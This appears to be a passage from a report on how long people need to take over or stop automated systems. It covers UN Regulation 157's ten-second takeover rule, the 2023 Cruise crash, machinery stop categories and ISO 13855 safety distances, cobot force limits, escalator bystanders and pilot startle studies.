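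Nuclear engineers use calculations to choose between a person and an automatic stop. A US standard for manual actions at nuclear plants sets criteria for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards. One edition sets time requirements that a plant must meet before its safety analysis may rely on the operator. A similar rule for AI would stop a provider from listing a stop button as a safeguard until it had shown that people could press it in time.

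Delaying irreversible actions works when waiting does little harm. For the AI agent that is about to erase a database, a rule that keeps deleted data for 24 hours gives a person about a day to act instead of eight seconds. It also leaves time to catch mistakes that nobody notices at first. But a delay doesn't help when waiting is dangerous, as it is for a car approaching a lorry, and it only helps if someone checks the pending actions before the time runs out.

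If none of these measures lowers the share enough, the remaining option is not to permit the use. The restriction can be narrow, for example covering only night driving or roads with short sight lines. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would approve a takeover experiment with real hazards in a real car without extreme precautions, and they ask why the public should then be able to buy such a car. One answer is that people also crash when they drive themselves, so a ban could do harm if the automated car were safer overall. A manufacturer that relies on this answer needs crash rates to support it, since a driver's right to brake does not show that the car is safer.

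## Requiring an automatic safe stop when no one takes over

Many rules for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles require the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't take over when prompted. The driver's reaction time then matters less, but where the car stops matters a great deal.

### What a minimal risk condition is

The minimal risk condition is the state the car ends up in, and the minimal risk manoeuvre is the braking and steering that get it there. SAE International's definition, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) cites, only requires the condition to reduce the risk of a crash. A car can therefore meet the definition and still be in danger, as long as driving on would have been riskier.

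How and where a vehicle should stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a fast road might respond to a minor sensor fault by moving to the hard shoulder and braking gently, while a slow city shuttle might halt immediately if its forward sensor is damaged. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for these manoeuvres, sets minimum requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, neither of which is designed to get the car out of the way of traffic.

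SAE International's levels also determine who has to bring the car to this state. At Level 3, the user decides whether and how to do so, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. Often there is no need, because a driver who takes over at a crash scene can steer around it. At Levels 4 and 5, the automated system must do it, although the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) considers the standard ambiguous on this point. A Level 3 car that keeps going after its driver has fallen asleep would therefore not contradict SAE International's definitions. They describe roles and impose no duties, so the duty to stop has to come from the law.

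### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

For Level 3 lane keeping, that law is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international forum on vehicle rules. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. As amended in 2023, it covers systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

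If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car goes through these steps:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. If the driver was watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, the car escalates the warning, which must now include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It may begin at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.
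4. The car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for no more than 4 m/s², which is about half of hard braking. It may brake harder for a very short time, for example to jolt the driver into paying attention.
5. The system switches itself off, and the car stays where it is until someone drives it away.

The car must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances. This can be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. Only cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may use the system above 60 km/h. A slower traffic-jam system may stop in its lane.

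At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for ten seconds travels 361 metres, and then needs another 163 metres and nine seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s². For an event known in advance, such as the exit where automated driving ends, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres ahead.

For an event the car could not foresee, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The problem may be less than ten seconds away, but the regulation requires the car to keep control during the ten seconds after the request. The car must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane, at any speed at which it may operate. If a lorry blocks the motorway, the car must therefore brake itself rather than sound an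 alarm, hold its speed and leave the braking to the driver.

### Collisions that are too close for a request

A separate rule covers imminent collisions, meaning those that the car can no longer avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre at once. It brakes as hard as necessary, up to its full braking ability, and may swerve if appropriate.

The regulation is most exact about a slower vehicle that cuts in. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the intrusion is longer than:

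*speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

The first term is half the time it takes to brake away the speed difference at 6 m/s², the same correction that applied to the driver facing the lorry. The second term leaves 0.35 seconds for everything that happens before the car brakes at that rate. If the other vehicle is 60 km/h slower, the limit is 1.74 seconds. The average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues combined was 2.72 seconds, so a typical driver would not even have touched the brake by then. (The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and it does not slow down further.)

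### Is ten seconds long enough?

Ten seconds is longer than most measured takeover times. Using the same distribution as for the lorry, about 0.3 per cent of drivers would not have responded when the manoeuvre begins. The share rises to about 2 per cent if longer notice slows people down as much as in the earlier estimate. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who were not under time pressure, took more than 20 seconds, so their cars would have started braking before they took over.

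Taking over late has milder consequences here than in the lorry example. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. A driver who needs twelve seconds may be startled and may annoy the people behind, but the car monitors the road the whole time.

The greater danger may come from drivers who respond too soon. Someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds could end the automated driving without knowing what is in the next lane, and Lu and colleagues' participants needed far longer than that to work out where the cars around them were. The regulation partly addresses this. If a driver merely takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors. But the Volvo experiments showed that looking is not always enough.

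Drivers who fall asleep get much more than ten seconds. The car must treat a driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and head movements, in the last 30 seconds. It must then warn the driver and issue a takeover request within 15 seconds of the warning. If every step takes as long as the rules allow, the car can begin to stop no earlier than 55 seconds after the driver last showed signs of being awake. At 130 km/h, it will have travelled almost two kilometres by then. This delay is acceptable if the automation is working well, but far too long to protect against a fault the automation has not detected.

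The regulation also limits the driver's right to intervene, although according to its introduction the driver can override the system at any time. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. Pressing the brake pedal hard enough slows the car, but turns the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. These limits make sense when a startled driver wrenches the wheel towards another car, but they would be harmful if the car's assessment of the danger were wrong and the driver's were right.

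### Level 2 drivers get no such period

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which UNECE treats as Level 2. The driver remains responsible and must supervise at all times. A car may warn an inattentive driver and eventually stop if the driver does not respond, but there is no ten-second period in which the system handles every hazard.

Oddly, a Level 3 driver who may be reading gets at least ten seconds to take over, while a Level 2 driver whose hands are legitimately off the wheel may get one or two. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects to hands-off systems for this reason in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, points out that drivers bear full legal responsibility while supervising a complex machine for long periods, and may have to step in within a split second. The research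 on silent failures supports him. A defender of the rules could reply that a supervising driver is at least looking at the road, and that most drivers on the Volvo track avoided the obstacle.

Regulation 157 is also meant to keep the two levels separate. When its system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to a function that keeps steering or holding the speed. Such a rule would have prevented the confusion in the Tesla crashes where drivers had cancelled the steering but not the speed control.

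### The new UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorway-type roads. In June 2026 the same UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to two different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in its vote, which was unanimous. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other agreement.

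The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification (United Nations, 2026). An official of the forum expects it to take effect in January 2027.

The new rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from features that do not. If a fallback user is missing or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The new term is more accurate than "minimal risk condition", since a car stopped in a live lane is rarely at the lowest possible risk.

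The drafts rely less on fixed values, such as the ten seconds, than Regulation 157 does. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the working group's co-chair says the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft prescribes no single, bright-line performance metric. A good safety case could justify fifteen seconds for one car and six for another, which fits the evidence better than one number for everyone. However, regulators will find it harder to check such an argument than to measure whether a car meets a fixed time.

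According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises proposed guidance, the rules establish when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The proposed examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that a manufacturer need not report that a car reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place, according to the summary of its paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If nobody has to report unsafe stops, regulators will struggle to find out how common they are.

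In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. If there is too little time for a handover, the car would have to skip it and go straight to a mitigated risk condition. The law would therefore require comparing the time available with the time a person needs. The car would also have to stop if the user was not suitably engaged by the end of the available time. Under another proposal, an advance notice to get ready would not start the handover, so a manufacturer could wake the driver early without using up the time for taking over.

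### Germany, the UK and California

National laws mostly describe the time in words. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a Level 3 car to alert the driver with "sufficient" time to take over, and the driver must then do so without undue delay. The automatic stop for these cars comes from UN Regulation 157. For Level 4 vehicles, the act itself requires a minimal risk condition, defined as a state that gives other road users and the people on board the greatest possible safety in the traffic at the time. The vehicle must enter this state by itself if it loses its radio link. A "technical supervisor", who may be in a control room, can also deactivate the vehicle. Once it has stopped, the supervisor must contact the people inside and arrange any measures needed to keep traffic safe. Few other rules require anyone to look after the stopped vehicle.

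Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a takeover request starts a "transition period". The period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and the car must be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't take over. The person is generally not liable for how the car drives during this period, so its length also determines when a driver who has slept through the alarm becomes responsible again. The number of seconds is set when each vehicle is authorised, not in the act. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

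California's Vehicle Code requires a car to alert the operator when its automated system fails, and to be capable of coming to a complete stop if the operator does not or cannot take control. The code doesn't specify how long the car should wait or where it should stop. Since July 2026, a newer California law has allowed emergency officials to declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its driverless cars to leave or avoid it.

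| Rule | If no one takes over | Time for the person |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | The car brakes to a standstill | At least 10 s, except after a severe failure |
| German Road Traffic Act (Level 3) | The stop follows from Regulation 157 | "Sufficient" time in reserve |
| German Road Traffic Act (Level 4) | The car enters a minimal risk condition | No driver needed |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car must deal with the situation safely | Long enough to prepare and take control |
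| California Vehicle Code | The car must be capable of a complete stop | None stated |

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

All these rules assume that stopping makes the situation safer. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped in San Francisco and then made things much worse by moving to a supposedly better place. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published the findings in January 2024. The events took place in this order:

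1. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car.
2. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her.
3. The car stopped. Its software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact from the side.
4. The software was designed to pull over after a collision of that kind, so the car set off again with the woman underneath.
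5. It dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h, before it stopped for good.

She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that decides whether to pull over or stay put after a collision.

Pulling over is normally right, because a car that always stayed in its lane after scraping a bumper would block traffic needlessly. The mistake was to treat the hard shoulder or kerb as safer without knowing what was under the car. A human driver who felt the impact would probably have got out to look.

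A stop button in a control room would hardly have helped. If the car sped up and slowed down steadily, the last 6 metres took about 3.5 seconds. A remote employee would have had less time than that to receive the pictures, realise that someone was under the car and send a command. The software had to be programmed before the crash to keep the car still.

### Robotaxis that stop in the way

Less serious cases are far more common. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 incidents that year of driverless cars interfering with its work, including cars that stopped in front of fire engines or at emergency scenes. That month, it reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured man, who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass. Whatever happened in that case, a stopped car can be safe for its passengers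 and still harm a patient by delaying an ambulance.

Many cars can also stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at the same time that a backlog built up. An employee who can answer one car within seconds may respond too late when many cars need help at once.

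In Wuhan, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic on 31 March 2026 because of a system failure, according to local police, and some passengers were stranded on busy elevated roads. A shared fault is a particular problem for automatic stops because cars that use the same software or network connection can all fail at the same time, which human drivers rarely do.

A stationary car on a fast road is a hazard, as the Ford crash in San Antonio showed. An in-lane stop therefore endangers the drivers behind, who get no takeover request to warn them. Hazard lights and gentle braking give them more time to notice, which is a good reason for the 4 m/s² limit on braking.

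### Why a bad stop may still be the better choice

An automatic stop can be dangerous, but it is often less dangerous than handing control to the driver. In the earlier example of a lorry 150 metres ahead, about 37 per cent of drivers braked too late when the car kept its speed of 108 km/h. If the car starts braking at 4 m/s² as soon as it detects the lorry, it stops in 112.5 metres, 37.5 metres short of the lorry. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but the lorry was already blocking the road and traffic behind would have had to stop anyway.

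The choice between an automatic stop and a driver takeover is closer when the road ahead is clear. If a sensor fails on an empty motorway at night, a driver who wakes up, takes the wheel and drives to the next exit achieves a better result than a car that stops in the middle lane. This is a reason to ask the driver first and to allow a takeover during the manoeuvre, as Regulation 157 does. It is also a reason to require cars to reach the hard shoulder where they can, since a person who has just woken up may steer badly.

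Robotaxis provide some evidence on a larger scale. Waymo's cars cannot hand control to a passenger, so they have to reach a safe state by themselves or with remote advice. Waymo has nevertheless reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in comparable areas, which makes it hard to argue that a car needs a person ready to take over to be safe. These figures cover all of the cars' driving, most of it ordinary, so they can't show that any particular stop was better than a handover would have been. They also leave out harm without a collision, such as a delayed ambulance.

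But an automatic stop cannot help with a failure the car does not detect, and a car that misreads an event may choose the wrong manoeuvre, as the Cruise car did. In these cases, a second system that checks the driving system may help more than a longer warning to the driver.

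## Setting emergency stops and protective stops on machinery

Factory machines also stop automatically, and their designers rely on this more than on people. In a protective stop, the machine stops itself, as when a hand breaks the light beam in front of a metal press. In an emergency stop, a person stops it, as when someone hits the red button after a colleague's sleeve catches in a roller. Many machines have both, but European law treats the emergency stop as the backup.

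### Why the red button comes last

The main European rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) (the Machinery Regulation). It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and covers most things with powered moving parts, from circular saws to warehouse robots, but not cars, aircraft or weapons.

Manufacturers must first remove or minimise hazards through the design, then add guards or protective devices against the remaining risks, and finally warn users about any risk that is left. On a conveyor, this could mean making most gaps beside the rollers too narrow for a hand, covering the others, and training the staff.

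The emergency stop must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer therefore can't leave a saw blade uncovered just because there is a stop button beside it. ISO (1996) already included this principle in an earlier edition of its emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, and gave the failure of another safeguard as an example of when the backup is useful. Article 14 of the AI Act does not rank its stop button below automatic protection in this way.

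The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop button to be easy to see and quick to reach, to work in every operating mode, and to stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The machine must then stay off until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2015 edition of ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. On a long production line, people must also be able to tell which section each button controls.

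None of these rules specifies a number of seconds, but several account for the time people need. People must be able to operate controls "without hesitation or loss of time". A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any faster, so manufacturers have to know how long stopping takes. Another of the regulation's design principles is to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A robot that was safe only while a worker watched it all day with a hand near the button would conflict with this principle, although the driver of a car with Level 2 automation has much the same job.

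### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | A slow conveyor that halts as soon as its motor stops |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | A heavy roller that would otherwise keep spinning |
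| 2 | The motors brake the machine, and the power stays on | A robot arm that holds still while a worker loads a part |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is suitable for pauses during normal work, and the Machinery Regulation requires the machine to monitor whether it stays still.

A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, can be the most dangerous kind. Suppose a grinding wheel takes three seconds to stop when its motor brakes it, but sixty seconds to coast to a halt without power. Cutting the power immediately exposes people to a spinning wheel for 57 seconds longer. The danger is worse with a crane that lifts scrap cars with an electromagnet, because cutting the power drops the car. The regulation prohibits machines from dropping what they are holding when the power fails, so the crane needs a reserve battery or some other way to hold the car.

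An emergency stop also doesn't necessarily make the electrics safe to touch. In *E-Stop*, Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, distinguishes stopping a dangerous movement from switching off the flow of energy. After an emergency stop, a motor's controller may still be live even though the motor can't turn, so an electrician who opened the cabinet could get a shock.

A machine designer therefore has to choose a stop for each hazard. Article 14 refers to a "safe state" for AI systems, but it leaves the choice of stop open and provides no categories.

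### The safety distance

A protective stop only helps if the machine has stopped before the person reaches it. ISO 13855 is the standard for working out how far away the sensor must be. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, gives its basic formula:

*S = (K × T) + DDS + Z*

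S is the distance between the sensor and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the hazard is gone. T includes the response time of the safety electronics, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.

The other two terms are allowances. DDS is the distance a body part can reach past the sensor before triggering it, such as when fingers slip between two light beams. Z covers things like measurement error and brakes that weaken with age. Earlier editions had only one allowance.

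If a robot stops 0.5 seconds after someone walks through a light beam, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. The beam must therefore be at least 0.8 metres from the robot, plus the allowances.

Without a beam, if a bystander needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press a button, the person approaching the machine keeps walking for 2 seconds and covers 3.2 metres. If 1.5 seconds is the average and the relative spread is the same as in the lorry example (a standard deviation of half the mean), about 41 per cent of bystanders would press too late to protect someone who started 3.2 metres away. For 99 per cent to press in time, the person would have to be about 7.2 metres away when the danger first became apparent. Using a sensor removes the need for most of that distance because it triggers the stop without anyone having to recognise the danger first.

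In the lorry example, the distance to the obstacle determined how much time the driver had. Machine designers can instead measure how long the machine takes to stop and then place the sensor far enough away. For T, they use the highest of ten measurements, according to Pilz, which avoids the error of relying on an average.

ISO describes the standard's approach speeds as proven in practice, but excludes people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 2 metres in half a second and reach the robot before it stopped. The standard also covers only people aged 14 and over, so a machine in a public place may need a different calculation.

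Some machines take so long to stop that no practical safety distance would protect people. An industrial centrifuge, for instance, may keep spinning for minutes. If an operator could open a movable guard and reach the danger before it has passed, the Machinery Regulation requires a lock that holds the guard shut until then. The manufacturer must therefore compare how long a person takes to reach the hazard with how long the machine takes to stop.

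### Robots that share space with people

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences, but many now work next to people. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers the methods for protecting those people. Its 2025 edition includes most of the guidance from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016. Three of the methods let designers avoid relying on anyone's reaction time.

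With monitored standstill, the robot stops when a person enters the shared area. Its motors stay on, as in a category 2 stop, and a safety system cuts the power if the robot moves. The worker can put a part in the gripper, and the robot resumes when the worker steps back.

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot can keep moving while a person is nearby, but it slows as the person gets closer and stops before they touch. The calculation then has to include the robot's own movement, and Pilz gives a version of the formula with an extra term for it.

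For example, a mobile robot moving towards a worker at 1 m/s might take 0.2 seconds to react and then 0.5 seconds to brake at 2 m/s². It would travel 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking. In those 0.7 seconds, the worker could walk 1.12 metres towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot must therefore begin its stop when the two are at least 1.57 metres apart, plus the allowances. At half the robot's speed, the distance before allowances falls to 0.88 metres, so slowing down early lets the robot work closer to people.

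Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each part of the body, based on when contact begins to hurt. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps a person against something and 280 newtons for a brief bump. The maximum speed for a bump follows from treating the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

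*v = F / √(μk)*

*μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)*

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the person and the robot. For the chest, the specification assumes a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 12 kg, μ is about 9.2 kg and the robot may move at up to 0.58 m/s.

At that speed, nobody has to press anything in time, because the robot can bump into a person without injuring them. But the calculation assumes blunt contact. A robot holding a knife could cause a serious wound at the same speed, so it would need a guard or one of the other methods.

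### Remote supervisors and AI in machinery

A driverless forklift may have a supervisor who watches it from another room. The Machinery Regulation lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and requires the system to alert them to dangerous situations. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

But the main protection does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles by itself, or do both if the risk requires it. Its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. The forklift must stop when someone steps in front of it, even if the supervisor is looking at another screen.

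The supervisor may use these remote commands only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera, and while the protective devices are working. Read literally, this condition applies to stopping the machine as well as starting it, so a broken camera would disable the remote stop when the supervisor might badly need it. The condition makes much more sense for starting or moving a machine.

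The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. For example, a robot arm that learns a faster way to stack boxes still must not swing into a walkway outside that space. Certain safety components that rely on machine learning must go through a special assessment before sale.

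The Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 14 isn't one of them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim was to avoid overlapping and inconsistent rules. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match those in the AI Act, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine.

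The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The Commission could copy Article 14's stop button rule almost word for word, but that would add a vague rule to a regulation that already has a more precise one. It would be better to make clear that a person overseeing an AI system is a backup, like the emergency stop button. Until there are dedicated standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers may rely on standards that the EU cites under the AI Act. If the EU cites the draft standard with the clause on reaction timeframe, they could rely on that too.

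### Why people don't press the button

In the escalator death of February 2026, passers-by had time to stop the machine but did not. The man fell shortly before five in the morning at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, and the escalator kept running until 5:21. About 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency services after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Two people tried to help by pulling at him briefly before moving on, Perez notes. Neither used the marked button, which would have stopped the escalator within seconds.

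The surveillance video can't show what the riders were thinking. Some may have thought the man was drunk or asleep, and those on the stairs next to the escalator may not have noticed the button. Others may have thought that only staff could use it. According to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority stressed in its statement that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency.

People are also less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. But Perez cites research on camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Such conflicts are easier to recognize as emergencies than a man lying at the bottom of an escalator.

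On 31 July 2026, a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station, and a fellow rider pressed the stop button. The woman escaped with a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *MBTA escalator's incident resulting in man's death sees second mishap* (2026). Publicity about the first case may have helped. But the rider was just ahead of the woman as she reached the bottom, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), so was probably close to a button.

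Even staff can take a while to stop a machine. WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) reports that a manager at a Washington Metro station shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider with a cart fell. That is a long time for someone whose clothes are caught in an escalator.

The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the stop buttons as they approach an escalator. This is sensible because a rider who knows where the button is won't have to find it in an emergency. It would not help a rider who doesn't realise there is an emergency.

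Factory workers usually know where the emergency stop button is, but they may hesitate to press it. An emergency stop can ruin a batch, damage a tool or halt a whole production line, and the person who pressed the button may have to justify it. Because the disruption is certain and immediate while the danger may turn out to be nothing, they may wait another second to be sure. Hesitating can be reasonable, since a sudden stop can itself hurt someone.

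Employers can make it easier for people to press the emergency stop by not blaming them for false alarms, and can also provide a milder option. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop that ends a process from an intervention after which the process can resume, such as when a driver pauses automatic parking while small children walk past. Toyota's factories have long used a similar system. A worker who spots a problem pulls a cord to call for help, and the line stops only if the team can't solve it in time. People will probably use a pause sooner than a shutdown because a mistaken pause is less disruptive. But a pause can't replace the emergency stop, because a worker with a trapped hand needs the machine to stop at once.

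### Robots that fall over

A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power ends one hazard but usually creates another by making the robot fall. The top of a rigid 1.7-metre pole that tips over from standing hits the ground at about 7 m/s. A robot's joints would fold, so its head might land more slowly, but probably still much faster than the 0.58 m/s calculated for a bump to the chest.

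A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails seems to break two rules in the Machinery Regulation, which requires machines to be stable enough not to fall and prohibits moving parts from falling when the power fails. However, if current technology cannot fully achieve an objective, the regulation requires manufacturers only to come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could rely on this provision, at least until somebody builds a humanoid that locks its joints and stays standing without power.

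The alternative is a category 1 stop, in which the robot kneels or sits down before its power goes off. It could also stand still with the power on, as in category 2, but this would not satisfy the rules for an emergency stop. Both stops depend on the software that keeps the robot balanced, which may be what has failed. ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively on legs or wheels. Its drafters will have to decide which stop these robots should use and what should happen when a robot can no longer balance.

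Kneeling also takes time. If a humanoid needs 0.2 seconds to detect an approaching person and 2 seconds to kneel, the person can walk 3.5 metres before the robot finishes kneeling. If the kneeling might fail, the designer must add the 1.7 metres within which the robot could fall on someone, for a total separation of 5.2 metres. A factory that had to keep everyone that far away would lose much of the benefit of a robot built to work alongside people.

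## Testing a pilot's final authority against startle and surprise

Cutting the power does not make an airliner in flight safe, just as it does not make a two-legged robot safe. Someone has to keep flying the aircraft until it lands. Aviation law gives final authority over the aircraft to one person on board, the pilot in command, whom the airline has trained far more thoroughly than drivers are. In several accidents, pilots with undisputed authority still could not use it in time.

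### Who has the final say

US law makes the pilot in command, normally the captain, "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft (section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency demands.

The international rules are much the same. imibo's *Pilot in command (PIC)* quotes Annex 2 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The annex makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain remains in charge while the autopilot or the first officer is flying. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats ICAO's sentence on final authority word for word.

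These rules clearly give the captain the final decision. A captain who distrusts the autopilot can disconnect it without proving a fault or asking anyone on the ground. But the rules don't cover whether the captain will understand the problem soon enough, or whether the aircraft will respond to the captain's commands. Both depend heavily on the aircraft's design, which regulators approve separately through certification. If the design relies on the pilot to correct a failure, engineers have to assume how many seconds the pilot will take.

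### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang. The person blinks, their muscles tense and their heart speeds up. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened, and it can occur in silence. A bird hitting the windscreen startles a pilot, while an aircraft that levels off when the pilot has set it to descend surprises them.

Many emergencies involve both startle and surprise, which delay people in different ways. The startle reflex is over quickly, although its effects on thinking can last longer. A surprised pilot has to give up one explanation and find another, which may take minutes. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of unexpected events from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that covers only surprise, meaning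 events that surprise the pilot "by violating expectations".

Martin and others (2016) tested how startle affected 18 airline pilots in a simulator. A loud bang and a fire warning came late in an approach through cloud, near the height at which pilots must decide whether to land. About a third reacted late or flew noticeably worse than they had without the bang.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies that airlines practise regularly: an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came as they do in regular practice, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies came unexpectedly. Landman and others (2017) found something similar with 20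 airline pilots who had practised recovering from a stall. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps when the stall surprised them.

A French simulator study shows how much time surprise can take. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, describes how 16 pilots were told to speed up and descend, but the automation levelled the aircraft off to keep it from going too fast. Only seven pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. When the researchers added a cue showing the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded correctly, and faster.

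These experiments were all small, so the exact proportions could easily differ in a larger group. But they all showed that practising an emergency doesn't guarantee a good response when it comes unannounced. An airline that measures its pilots only in scheduled tests will probably overestimate how well they would respond to a surprise.

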